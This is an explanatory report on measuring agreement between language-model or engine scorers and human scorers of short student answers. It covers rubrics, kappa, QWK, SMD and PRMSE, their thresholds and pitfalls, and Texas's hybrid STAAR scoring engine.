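# Agreement between language models and human scorers on short written student answers

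## Short written answers, rubrics and the people who score them

A constructed response is an answer that a student writes rather than chooses from a list. On school tests it is usually between a phrase and a paragraph long. Constructed-response questions can show a student's reasoning better than multiple-choice questions can, but someone has to read the answers, which is expensive. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* (Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, 2023) reports that the state's tests produce over six million written responses, including essays. *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items* (Liu, Brew and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1993 estimate that scoring ten constructed responses cost about $30, compared with about one cent for multiple-choice questions of the same reliability.

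Software has scored student writing since the 1960s, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do it too. Machine scores are usually tested by comparing them with human scores. Human-human agreement is how closely two people's scores match when they score the same answers independently. Human-machine agreement is how closely the machine's scores for those answers match the human scores. The machine passes if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), for instance, requires the state's scoring engine to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another.

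The consequences of a wrong score depend on how the score is used. Formative scores guide teaching and practice, as when a teacher uses quiz results to decide what to review. Summative scores are used to certify students, rank them or hold schools to account. A wrong score on a practice quiz does little harm and can be corrected in the next lesson, while one on a graduation exam may keep a student from getting a diploma. Liu and colleagues concluded that c-rater, a scoring tool from the testing organisation ETS, could not replace human scorers but could help teachers in low-stakes classroom work. They also report a pilot in which 258 students revised an answer about how the sun helps animals survive. Students who received immediate automated feedback gained 0.38 standard deviations, and students who received feedback from their teacher the next day gained 0.41.

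### One question and three answers

Suppose a science test contains this question: "A glass of cold lemonade stands on a table on a hot day. Drops of water appear on the outside of the glass. Explain why." Scorers need written rules for what an answer must contain to earn each score. Those rules are the rubric, and here they might read:

- 2 points: the student explains that the water comes from water vapour in the air and that it turns to liquid because the glass cools it.
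- 1 point: the student gives only one of these ideas.
- 0 points: the student gives neither.

Two scorers read three invented answers.

| Student's answer | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| "There is water in the air as a gas. The cold glass cools it down and it turns into liquid." | 2 | 2 |
| "The lemonade leaks out through tiny holes in the glass." | 0 | 0 |
| "Warm air hits the cold glass and the moisture sticks to it." | 2 | 1 |

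Scorer A takes "moisture" to mean water vapour and thinks that warm air hitting cold glass implies the cooling, so A reads the answer as a twelve-year-old's explanation in everyday words. Scorer B also accepts "moisture" but objects to "sticks", because the student may imagine droplets that were already liquid when they landed on the glass, and nothing in the sentence rules that out. Neither scorer is careless; they disagree because the rubric doesn't say how much to infer. A scoring note ("do not accept 'sticks' for condensation") would settle how to score this answer but not other unusual answers.

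Real rubrics also leave room for judgement. Under the State of Indiana's *English/Language Arts 2-point Constructed-Response (CR) Rubric* (2014), a reading answer earns 1 point instead of 2 if some of its information is "too general, too simplistic, or not supported by the text", and the scorer has to decide how general is too general.

Writing a longer rubric does not always fix this. Liu and colleagues took four science questions with holistic rrubrics, under which a scorer judges the answer as a whole, and broke each rubric into a checklist of ideas. The early checklists had 12 to 18 ideas per question, and human agreement was poor, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between 0.33 and 0.52. QWK corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. Agreement improved substantially after the team cut each list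 to between 6 and 10 ideas. Changing the rubric also changed the scores that answers received. One student wrote that a metal spoon in hot water feels hottest because metal heats up and cools down faster than wood or plastic, then added that metal "can absorb the heat at a quicker pace". Holistic scorers gave credit for partial understanding, but under the checklist the answer scored a level lower because the idea about absorbing heat was wrong. Whether a machine's score is correct therefore depends on the rubric as well as the question.

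### From sample answers to a final score

Testing programmes go through several steps to get from a rubric to a score. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, the United States' national test, is a well-documented example. NCES, the federal statistics centre that runs it, supplies 200 sample responses for each question. Subject specialists choose some of these as anchor papers, which illustrate each score, and others for practice and a qualifying test. NCES says that scorers then train in teams of 10 to 12 under a trainer and a supervisor, who may refine the scoring guide as difficult answers turn up.

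For long answers and the more complex short ones, each scorer has to qualify. NCES's *Qualifying Sets* (2008) describes sets of 10 to 12 papers whose scores the programme has already fixed. A scorer must match those scores exactly on 90 percent of papers for two-point questions, 80 percent for three-point questions and 70 percent for questions with four to six points. A scorer who falls short may get more training, work on probation or leave the team for that question. Massachusetts has its scorers answer each test question themselves, then gives them two chances to qualify.

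During scoring, a second person independently reads some of the answers. NCES's *Science Interrater Agreement* gives the share as 5 percent for large samples and 25 percent for small ones. State programmes typically double-score 10 to 20 percent, according to *The Quest for Consistency* by the scoring contractor Measurement Inc., though Massachusetts has two people score every high-school answer in mathematics and science.

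When two scorers disagree, a programme can send the answer to a more expert reader, whose decision becomes the resolved score. In the lemonade example, a scoring leader might side with Scorer B and record a 1. Resolution is awkward when only a sample of answers gets a second reading, because it corrects scores only for students in that sample. A resolved score also usually contains less individual error than a single reading, so a machine's agreement with resolved scores is not quite comparable to two people's agreement with each other.

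Even trained scorers sometimes give a higher or lower score than an answer warrants, as Palermo (2022) notes in writing about a programme with thousands of scorers. Agreement statistics don't show how often this happens, because two scorers who make the same mistake agree perfectly. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* likewise states that the amount or type of scorer error can't be determined from agreement statistics alone.

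### How consistent trained people are

A study of university statistics courses gives some idea of how closely careful human scorers agree. Lloyd, Beckman and colleagues (2022), in *Foundations for AI-Assisted Formative Assessment Feedback*, reused answers that 1,935 students had given to six short questions for an earlier project. Four people scored them on a 0-2 rubric with examples at each level: the instructor who wrote the questions, another experienced instructor and two graduate students. The abstract reports a QWK above 0.74 for every pair of scorers, but in the detailed results the second instructor, whose scores were available for only two questions, agreed with the others at 0.71 to 0.74. The other three scorers agreed with one another at 0.79 to 0.83.

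The instructor who wrote the rubric applied it to some of the same answers twice, seven years apart, without looking back at the first scores. The two sets of scores agreed at 0.88, which is higher than the agreement between any two different people and gives a rough ceiling for agreement on these questions.

Less experienced scorers fall well short of that ceiling. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks*, Beckman, Burke and colleagues (2024) trained four undergraduates for a week on four of the same questions. On the first day, when the students had only a model solution and spoken guidance, their agreement with the instructor ranged from 0.46 to 0.72. On the fifth day, with the full rubric, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. The most experienced student did not improve. Ten weeks later, everyone rescored the fifth day's answers. Agreement with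 their own earlier scores was 0.82 for the instructor and 0.57 to 0.74 for the undergraduates. Because training and rubric changed together, their effects cannot be separated.

Machine scorers are judged against human-human agreement, which varies from scorer to scorer. A machine that matched the instructor at 0.60 would look as good as one of the trained undergraduates and clearly worse than the other three. Agreement also depends on which answers are scored. Lloyd and colleagues trained a neural network that matched three of their scorers at 0.74 to 0.82, close to the human range. But they had picked its 653 test answers to include those on which people agreed best. Three or four people had scored 458 of them unanimously, so borderline answers like the one about moisture would have been rarer than in an ordinary class.

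### Fine-tuned scorers and prompted models

Two kinds of language model are used to score short written answers. A fine-tuned scorer is a model trained further on human-scored answers to the same question whose answers it will score. A prompted model is a general-purpose model that receives the question, the rubric and sometimes a few scored examples in its prompt, with no further training.

The fine-tuned scorer needs far more human work before use. Developers want hundreds or thousands of scored answers, and they cannot use all of them for training. Liu and colleagues had 475 to 550 answers per question for c-rater, an older kind of tool that also learns from scored answers. They set some aside for training the human scorers and for testing, which left 160 to 206 for building each model. They suspected that this small number made the scores less reliable. By contrast, ACT (2026), the college-admissions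 testing organisation, had about 14,000 hand-scored essays for training and checking its engine.

A prompted model can start with a handful of examples or none, which is much of its appeal to a teacher with a new quiz, but checking it takes no less work than checking a model trained for the task. Both need a set of answers that were not used to train the model or adjust its prompt, preferably with two independent human scores for each answer. A good result may not carry over to another setting. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. A school that changes any of these would be unwise to rely on the old figure.

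### The validation argument

Agreement with human scores matters only as part of a longer argument about what the machine's scores mean. That argument has four steps, and each can fail.

1. The rubric defines the skill. It may define it badly. A student could memorise a sentence about water vapour, earn 2 points for the lemonade question and have no idea why a bathroom mirror fogs up.
2. Trained people apply the rubric as its writers intended. They may instead share a misreading or a bias, and a model that learns from their scores will pick it up.
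3. The machine reproduces the human scores. It may do so only on average, and do much worse on unusual answers or for particular groups of students.
4. Teachers and officials can therefore read the machine's scores as they would read human ones. This follows only if the machine's errors resemble those of one more human scorer, and they may not.

ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) is most demanding about the last step. If a programme assigns answers to scorers at random, any student could get a harsh scorer. A machine scores every student, so if it always withholds a point for "sticks", every student who explains condensation in everyday language loses that point. If those students are mostly still learning English, the test becomes partly a test of English, though the overall agreement figure might barely change. ETS also notes that a high correlation does not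 show that two scores measure the same thing, since reading and mathematics scores often correlate strongly too. It treats close agreement with people as "only the start of the evidence".

### Evidence beyond agreement

A machine can give the right score for a bad reason. It might give the first lemonade answer 2 points because it is longer than the other two, rather than because the student linked cooling to a change of state. Some bad reasons are easy to test for. Liu and colleagues checked whether longer answers earned higher scores and found almost no relation, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.14 for c-rater and 0.09 to 0.16 for people. ETS recommends checking that nonsensical answers do not receive high scores.

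Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), a group at ETS, set out what evidence should support scoring with generative AI. They ask for more than they ask of older engines, which calculate known features of a text such as its grammatical errors, partly because nobody can easily inspect how a language model arrives at a score. The same model may also score the same answer differently on a second run, so developers have to measure how often that happens. The group also wants evidence linking the scores to human ratings. A fine-tuned scorer is linked to them through its training data, whereas for a prompted model the only evidence may be comparisons with human ratings made afterwards.

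Unlike older engines, language models can write out reasons for a score, but those reasons also need checking. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, compared a human scorer's reasons with those of seven models on 30 emails by American students of Chinese. GPT-4o's scores agreed with that scorer's at 0.86, close to the 0.87 between the two human scorers, while OpenAI's o1 reached only 0.66. Yet among the answers on which model and human gave the same score, o1's reasons most resembled the human's, averaging 0.60 on a measure of textual similarity where 1 means identical. Reasons were generally more alike when the scores differed by a point than when they matched. The sample is tiny, and the similarity measure is crude, since two people can word the same reason quite differently. Even so, the results offer little evidence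 that matching scores come from matching reasons. The reasons a model writes down also need not be what produced its score. A more direct check is to replace "moisture" with "water vapour" in the third lemonade answer, leaving "sticks" where it is, and see whether the score changes.

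## How agreement is calculated and what the usual thresholds mean

Suppose 100 students answered the lemonade question, and a person and a machine each scored every answer from 0 to 2. This table uses invented counts to show how often each combination of scores occurred.

| | Machine: 0 | Machine: 1 | Machine: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 0 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| Human: 1 | 2 | 28 | 10 | 40 |
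| Human: 2 | 0 | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 22 | 39 | 39 | 100 |

Exact agreement is the share of answers that got the same score from both scorers. These answers lie on the diagonal and total 20 + 28 + 27, or 75 percent. Adjacent agreement is the share with scores exactly one point apart, here 8 + 2 + 10 + 3, or 23 percent. The last 2 percent are two points apart. Some researchers count exact matches as adjacent too, including Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*. By their definition, the example has 98 percent adjacent agreement. That figure can mislead, because a machine could reach 100 percent by giving every answer a 1.

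### Correcting for chance

Exact agreement can make a machine scorer look better than it is, because two scorers sometimes match by chance. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) reports exact and within-one-mark match rates but warns that they "do not establish agreement", partly because they are not corrected for chance.

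Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, makes that correction. In the example, the person gave 30 percent of the answers a 0, and the machine gave 22 percent a 0. If the machine had assigned its scores at random in those proportions, both would have given a score of 0 on 6.6 percent of the answers (0.30 × 0.22). The same calculation gives 15.6 percent for scores of 1 and 11.7 percent for scores of 2, so chance alone would produce 33.9 percent agreement.

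Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339) = 0.62

Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, so if a model gives an answer 2 points, it makes no difference whether the human scorer gave 0 or 1. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point difference counts as 1 and a two-point difference as 4.

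QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The example has 23 one-point differences and 2 two-point differences, whose squares add up to 23 + 8 = 31, or 0.31 per answer. Random scores with the same row and column totals would produce, on average, 47.8 one-point differences and 18.3 two-point differences, whose squares add up to 121, or 1.21 per answer. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.31/1.21 = 0.74. Published formulas usually also divide every squared difference by the square of the largest possible difference, but this divisor cancels out.

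### Comparing averages and variation

In the example, the machine scored 20 answers higher than the person did and only 5 lower, and its average score was 1.17 against the person's 1.00. The standardized mean difference (SMD) expresses the gap between the two averages in standard deviations, so that people can compare it across score scales.

SMD = (machine average − human average) / standard deviation of the scores = 0.17 / 0.77 = 0.22

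The 0.77 is the standard deviation of the human scores. Some researchers, including Liu and colleagues, pool the human and machine standard deviations, which makes no difference here to two decimal places. SMD only compares averages, so a machine that scores weak answers too high and strong ones too low will have an SMD of 0 if the errors cancel out. Finding that pattern requires breaking the errors down by human score.

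Correlation does not detect whether a machine scores consistently too high or too low. If a machine scored every answer exactly one point too high, its correlation with the human scores would still be perfect. QWK reflects both the correlation and such differences. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) approximates QWK as the correlation multiplied by a penalty for differences in average and spread. In the example, the correlation is 0.762 and the penalty is 0.976, which gives 0.744. The penalty is so mild that a machine can score noticeably too high and still have a respectable QWK.

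The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers and not from scorers or error. Researchers can calculate a single ICC for three or more scorers, whereas they usually have to calculate a separate kappa for each pair. One of the several versions of ICC, written ICC(2,1), treats the scorers as a sample from a larger pool and counts a difference between their averages as disagreement. For the example it is 0.75, almost the same as QWK. Fleiss and Cohen explained this resemblance in a 1973 paper on the equivalence of the two measures. The corresponding ICC for the average of the two scores is higher, at 0.85, because averaging cancels some of the errors. Published ICCs are therefore directly comparable only if they are the same version.

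### The 2012 thresholds

The most widely used thresholds come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. All three authors worked at ETS. Suppose that two people who scored the lemonade answers independently had a QWK of 0.82. The machine's results would then be:

| Statistic | Threshold | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-machine QWK | at least 0.70 | 0.74 | pass |
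| Drop from human-human QWK | less than 0.10 | 0.08 | pass |
| SMD | below 0.15 | 0.22 | fail |

The failure on SMD matters because a small difference on each question adds up over a whole test. On a test of ten such questions, worth 20 points in total, the machine would give the average student 1.7 points more than a human scorer would. If the machine scored some students and humans scored others, the students scored by the machine would have an unearned advantage.

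The 0.70 threshold is based on how much of the variance in the human scores the machine's scores account for. A correlation of 0.70 squared is 0.49, so they account for about half, and error accounts for the rest. QWK can't be higher than the correlation when the correlation is positive, so a QWK of 0.70 implies a correlation of at least 0.70. Half is a natural cutoff, but agreement doesn't change abruptly there, and Liu and colleagues call the choice of kappa thresholds "rather arbitrary". For their own low-stakes science questions, they used a set of labels from 1977 that counts 0.61 to 0.80 as "good". A machine with a QWK of 0.65 would be good under those labels but unacceptable under the 2012 standard.

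Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for machine scores that complement human scores on high-stakes tests. They also wanted other evidence, such as how the scores relate to independent measures and how they affect different groups of students. The agreement metrics and thresholds are more widely used than the rest of the framework. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) applies the 0.70 benchmark to generative AI graders for schools, and the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR hybrid scoring study* lists exact agreement, QWK and SMD as the metrics for its own scoring engine.

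### Removing human error

All of these statistics treat the human score as correct. But if two trained people's scores correlate at only 0.82, some of the machine's apparent errors are human errors. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) corrects for this by comparing the machine's scores with true scores. An answer's true score is the average it would get from a very large number of trained scorers. Nobody can observe the true score of a single answer, but having two people score the same answers is enough to estimate the overall amount of human error.

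In the example, the human scores have a variance of 0.60. With a correlation of 0.82 between scorers, 82 percent of that variance, or 0.492, comes from true differences between answers. The other 0.108 is human error. The machine's average squared difference from the human scores was 0.31. If the human errors are random and unrelated to the machine's errors, that figure includes the 0.108 of human error, and the machine's average squared error against the true scores is 0.31 − 0.108 = 0.202.

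Giving every answer the average true score would produce a mean squared error of 0.492, the variance of the true scores. PRMSE is the proportion by which the machine's scores reduce that error.

PRMSE = 1 − (machine's squared error against the true scores) / (variance of the true scores) = 1 − 0.202/0.492 = 0.59

A second human scorer, judged in the same way, would have a squared error of 0.108 and a PRMSE of 0.78. The machine's squared error is nearly twice that, although QWK drops only from 0.82 to 0.74. The machine therefore looks considerably worse in this comparison than it did against the 2012 thresholds.

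Some of the shortfall is easy to fix. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that splits PRMSE into parts. The squared correlation between the machine's scores and the true scores is 0.71. PRMSE is lower than that by 0.06 because the machine's average is too high, and by another 0.06 because its scores are too spread out given how often it is wrong. A developer can adjust the average and spread after building the model, at least if the machine gives fractional scores. Raising the correlation requires a better model or better training data.

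### Human-human agreement as a benchmark

Comparing machine-human agreement with human-human agreement seems to account for human error, since poor human scoring lowers both figures. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, tested this with simulated data, where the true scores are known. They created 10,000 responses and 200 simulated scorers, in groups whose scores correlated at about 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 or 0.80. They then evaluated the same set of machine scores against pairs of scorers from each group.

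The machine's correlation with the average of two scorers was 0.86 when the scorers were consistent and 0.69 when they were not. But its lead over human-human agreement, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, was largest with the least consistent scorers. A developer could therefore make a machine look better by using less consistent scorers. When the team ranked 25 simulated machines by this difference, each with a different pair of scorers, some nearly perfect machines ranked below mediocre ones. PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 when the same machine was compared with different scorers, and it ranked the 25 machines in the right order.

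Machine-human agreement can therefore exceed human-human agreement. Two people's scores both contain errors, but a machine trained on many people's scores can average some of those errors out. In the lemonade example, a machine that predicted the true scores perfectly would have a correlation of 0.91 (the square root of 0.82) with a single human scorer. Uto calculated similar upper limits for essay collections in which the target is the average or sum of two human scores. On one collection of essays by English learners, human-human QWK averaged only 0.50, but the upper limit for a machine was 0.82. A published scoring model had reached about 0.69, above human-human agreement but well below the limit, though it used a somewhat different split of the data.

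PRMSE requires answers with two independent human scores. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 such answers, or perhaps 500 if the scorers correlate above 0.65. With 100 double-scored answers and inconsistent scorers, some of their estimates were around 1.6, even though the statistic's maximum is 1. PRMSE also assumes that human errors are random, so a mistake that all the trained scorers share counts as part of the true score.

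### What a lower PRMSE does to students' results

The threshold for an acceptable PRMSE should depend on how a lower PRMSE affects students. Casabianca and colleagues studied this with data from 11,532 students who took a test that schools use to decide who needs help with English. The part they analysed had 26 multiple-choice reading questions and six written ones. They chose one written question, which asked students to describe a picture and was scored from 0 to 2. ETS's c-rater scored this question extremely well, with a PRMSE of 0.986.

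The team then altered the machine's scores in 18 ways. Six added random noise, seven shifted the average, two changed the spread, and three matched the spread of the human or true scores. Two of those three also matched the average. For each set of altered scores, the team recalculated the students' overall written-language scores and sorted the students into four performance levels. They did this for the full test (where the altered question carried 4.7 percent of the points), a version with only three written questions (5.6 percent), and a short version with three written questions and 13 reading questions (8.7 percent).

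The table gives the share of students who stayed in the same performance level as when people had scored the question.

| Version of the machine's scores | PRMSE | QWK | Full test | Fewer written questions | Short test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.99 | 0.90 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Some noise | 0.70 | 0.74 | 98.2% | 98.0% | 96.7% |
| Most noise | 0.46 | 0.57 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 90.0% |
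| Largest shift in average | 0.66 | 0.78 | 99.1% | 99.0% | 92.2% |
| Much wider spread | 0.68 | 0.85 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.7% |

Adding noise to the machine's scoring distorted students' test scores the most. On the full test, the typical difference between scores based on machine and human scoring rose from 2.5 points with the unaltered machine to 6.7 with the most noise. On the short test, it rose from 7.9 to 16.7 points, or 23 percent of a standard deviation. These are large effects for one question. If a machine scores several questions on a test, each needs a higher PRMSE to keep the total effect small.

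The version with the largest shift easily passes the 0.70 threshold for QWK, yet on the short test it moved almost 8 percent of students to a different level, most of them from the lowest level to the one above. It would have failed the SMD threshold, since the shift was more than half a standard deviation, so it makes sense to apply the two thresholds together.

Casabianca and colleagues suggest 0.70 as a possible minimum for PRMSE. Between 0.70 and about 0.95, they would also consider the stakes and how much of the total score the machine contributes. The evidence for 0.70 is fairly thin. The version with a wider spread fell below it and did almost no harm, while the version with some noise met it and changed the level of 3.3 percent of students on the short test. The worst drops were also sudden. Adding slightly more noise cut the share of students whose level stayed the same on the short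 test from 95.8 to 90.5 percent, probably because a large group with the same number of points crossed a boundary together. If the boundary had been elsewhere, the drop might have come at a different PRMSE. The study also covers only one question, and a small effect on total scores doesn't show that the question's own scores are valid.

The same researchers report a question for which QWK was 0.86 and SMD 0.01, both excellent, while PRMSE was only 0.25. They don't explain the conflict. If machine and human scores have the same average and spread, a QWK of 0.86 implies a PRMSE of at least 0.72, and even if the spreads differed greatly, PRMSE could not fall below about 0.43. So the QWK and PRMSE figures can't both describe the same scores on the same answers. Perhaps one used rounded scores and the other did not, or the double-scored answers were too few or unusual. The conflict is a reason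 to check the data before trusting either figure, but only weak evidence that QWK can be high when a machine scores badly.

### How the spread of scores moves the coefficients

A more serious problem with QWK is that it depends on which students take the test. In the lemonade table, moving the 75 matching scores along the diagonal can change QWK even if all 25 disagreements stay where they are.

| Matching scores of 0, 1 and 2 | Exact agreement | Kappa | QWK | SMD |
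|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 28, 27 (original) | 75% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| 5, 65, 5 (bunched in the middle) | 75% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 36, 3, 36 (at the ends) | 75% | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The machine makes the same errors in each row, but its QWK ranges from 0.36 to 0.82. When most answers deserve a 1, two random scorers would rarely differ by much, so the expected disagreement in the formula's denominator falls from 1.21 to 0.48. The same errors are then larger relative to the expected disagreement, which lowers QWK. ICC changes in much the same way because it also compares error with the total variation in scores. PRMSE is also affected. If human error stayed the same size, PRMSE in the bunched class would be about −0.7, which is worse than giving every answer the average score.

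Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023), in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, altered a real table of essay scores on a scale from 0 to 3. The original table had a QWK of 0.765. When they made more of the matches fall on a score of 1 but kept exact agreement at 66 percent, QWK dropped to 0.599. A programme using the 0.70 threshold would accept the first result and reject the second.

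In extreme cases, kappa can be low even when two raters agree on nearly every essay. Doewes and colleagues describe two raters who give the same score to more than 99 percent of 1,000 essays, nearly always a 9, but their QWK is 0.488. Yannakoudakis and Cummins give a less extreme pass/fail example, in which a machine agrees with the human scores on 80 percent of the essays in each of two sets. Its kappa is 0.60 in the set where half the essays deserve to pass and 0.49 in the set where 80 percent do.

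### Scale length and pooled questions

The number of possible scores also affects measured agreement. Suppose the lemonade scores only showed whether an answer earned full marks, so that 0 and 1 became one category. Exact agreement would rise from 75 to 85 percent, because confusing 0 with 1 would no longer be an error, but QWK would fall from 0.74 to 0.67, below the threshold. When Yannakoudakis and Cummins grouped real exam scores from a 40-point scale into fewer and fewer categories, QWK fell more than any other measure they tried.

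Developers can benefit from this, intentionally or not. Doewes and colleagues trained models on essays with two human scores each, combining the scores in different ways. For one essay question, a model trained on the average of the two scores had a QWK of 0.675, while one trained on the sum had a QWK of 0.702, which passed the 0.70 threshold. Doubling every score leaves QWK unchanged, so the gain probably comes from rounding. Scores of 2 and 3 average 2.5, which has to be rounded to 2 or 3, but their sum of 5 needs no rounding. Linear weighted kappa, which counts a two-point error twice as much as a one-point error rather than four times as much, as QWK does, changed much less in most of these comparisons. It would need its own threshold, though, since the 0.70 was meant for QWK.

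Pooling answers to different questions can greatly inflate the coefficients. For example, 90 students might score 0 and 10 score 1 on a hard question, while 90 score 2 and 10 score 1 on an easy one. A machine that ignores the answers could give everyone 0 on the hard question and 2 on the easy one. Its QWK would be 0 on each question, but combining the 200 answers into one table would give a QWK and an ICC of 0.95. The pooled coefficients are high because the machine's scores match the difference in difficulty between the questions, even though it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A pooled figure is therefore hard to interpret without the figures for individual questions.

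### The case for QWK

Yannakoudakis and Cummins recommend against Cohen's kappa in any form and prefer a coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet, whose estimate of chance agreement is lower when scores bunch together. They argue that the usual correction for chance assumes scorers guess at random on every answer, which trained people don't do. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, after finding unstable or misleading QWK values under various dataset sizes, score distributions and score ranges. They favour variants of AC2, the version of Gwet's coefficient for ordered scores. In the three versions of the lemonade table, AC2 with squared weights is 0.77, 0.87 and 0.80, so it varies much less than QWK.

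Steadiness can also be a drawback. In the bunched class, a machine that gave every answer a 1 would match the human scores 77 percent of the time, more often than the real machine. Its QWK would be 0, and its AC2 would be 0.93. If scoring is meant to tell better answers from worse ones, a low QWK is appropriate and a high AC2 would be seriously misleading.

The same defence works against one of Yannakoudakis and Cummins's examples, which compares two machines that decide whether essays pass. One agrees with the human scores on 40 percent of essays and has a kappa of 0.12, while the other agrees on 65 percent and has a kappa of 0. They consider this a paradox. But the second machine passes 75 percent of the essays that deserve to pass and 75 percent of those that deserve to fail, so it can't tell good essays from bad ones and its kappa should be 0. The first machine is far too harsh, but every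 essay it passes deserves to pass.

QWK is worth keeping for other reasons too. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) points out that giving a 5 to an essay that deserves a 6 is a minor error and giving it a 1 is a severe one, a difference that plain accuracy ignores. Even Yannakoudakis and Cummins found that, when the total amount of error was held constant, coefficients with squared weights fell as individual errors grew larger, while those with linear weights rose slightly. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) adds that researchers have used QWK for this kind of task for well over a decade, which makes new results easier to compare with old ones.

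Squaring is a convention, and it may not suit a particular rubric. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) argues that the fixed penalty does not necessarily reflect what the rubric's levels mean or what matters for teaching. In the lemonade question, scoring a 1 as a 2 carries the same penalty as scoring a 0 as a 1. A teacher might care much more about the first error, because a student who gave half an explanation would take the score to mean that nothing is missing.

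Doewes and colleagues recommend looking at the full table of human and machine scores as well as the QWK. Publishing the table takes almost no effort. From the lemonade table, for example, a reader can calculate exact and adjacent agreement, kappa, QWK, SMD and ICC, and can see that the machine gave full marks to 10 answers that the human scorer gave only 1 point.

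## Texas: validating a scoring engine on millions of state-test answers

Texas uses exact agreement, QWK and SMD to check a scoring engine that determines most of the scores for written answers on its state tests, known as STAAR. It began using the engine in December 2023, after redesigning the tests to include more writing. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives detailed results for the spring 2024 reading tests in grades 3 to 8 and the high-school courses English I and English II. Each of the eight tests had two short-answer questions and one essay question, and students wrote 9.69 million responses in total. No comparable report for 2025 or 2026 seems to be public.

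For each question, Cambium Assessment, which makes the engine, trains two models on human-scored answers and combines their results. The models use measures of grammar, spelling and sentence variety, along with features that represent an answer's meaning. The engine is therefore more like a fine-tuned scorer than a prompted model. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that state officials stress that the engine does not "learn" from one response to the next. This is correct, though Cambium did retrain it once on that spring's answers before producing the final scores.

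### How the hybrid system works

The agency calls the system hybrid because people and the engine share the scoring. In spring 2024 it worked in five steps.

1. Before the tests, Cambium trained the engine on students' answers to the same questions in earlier trials.
2. The engine scored every answer. Fixed rules gave some answers an automatic zero, including blank answers, "I don't know" and answers mostly in Spanish.
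3. People scored a random 10 percent of answers, plus answers with certain unusual features and answers on which the engine had low confidence. They did not see the engine's scores.
4. A few days after testing ended, Cambium retrained the engine on hand-scored answers from the random sample and had it score everything again. Any newly flagged answers went to people.
5. If a person had scored an answer, the human score was final. Otherwise the engine's score was.

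To measure confidence, Cambium trained another model to predict from the two scoring models' outputs whether the engine's score would match the final human score. Confidence would probably be low if, for example, one model strongly favoured 2 points for a lemonade answer and the other leaned towards 1. People scored the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence. The original engine and the retrained one each flagged a tenth, but not always the same answers, so together they flagged 16 percent of the short answers. Including the random sample and the unusual answers, people scored 28 percent of the short answers. They also scored 28 percent of all responses, including essays, which left 72 percent to the engine.

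Most of the unusual short answers contained many words that were not in the engine's training data. Expert scorers gave a score of zero to at least 99 percent of these answers on every question, and the agency suggests in its report that people may not need to read them in future.

The automatic zeros are harder to assess. They went to about 2 percent of short answers and 10 percent of essays, mostly essays of eight words or fewer and essays that largely copied the reading passage or the instructions. No person read these responses as part of the normal process. The agreement statistics also leave them out, so they can't show how often the rules gave a zero to an answer that deserved more.

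### Editing questions and reading questions

Eight of the 16 short-answer questions test editing. Students rewrite one or more sentences to make them clear and correct, and score 0 or 1. They earn the point for a complete sentence that expresses the ideas clearly and effectively, according to *STAAR Spring Short Constructed Response Rubrics* (2024), a summary from Education Service Center Region 13, one of the state's regional support centres for schools. The other eight questions ask about a reading passage and are worth 2 points. An accurate answer with accurate and complete evidence from the text earns both points, and a partial answer earns 1.

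The table gives averages for the random sample of about 630,000 short answers and for the answers on which the engine had low confidence.

| Answers | Exact agreement, two people | Exact agreement, engine and final human score | QWK, two people | QWK, engine and final human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing, random sample | 93.9% | 95.7% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Reading, random sample | 75.8% | 78.5% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
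| All 16 questions, random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Editing, low confidence | 88.5% | 84.7% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Reading, low confidence | 69.4% | 60.4% | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| All 16 questions, low confidence | 78.9% | 72.5% | 0.69 | 0.61 |

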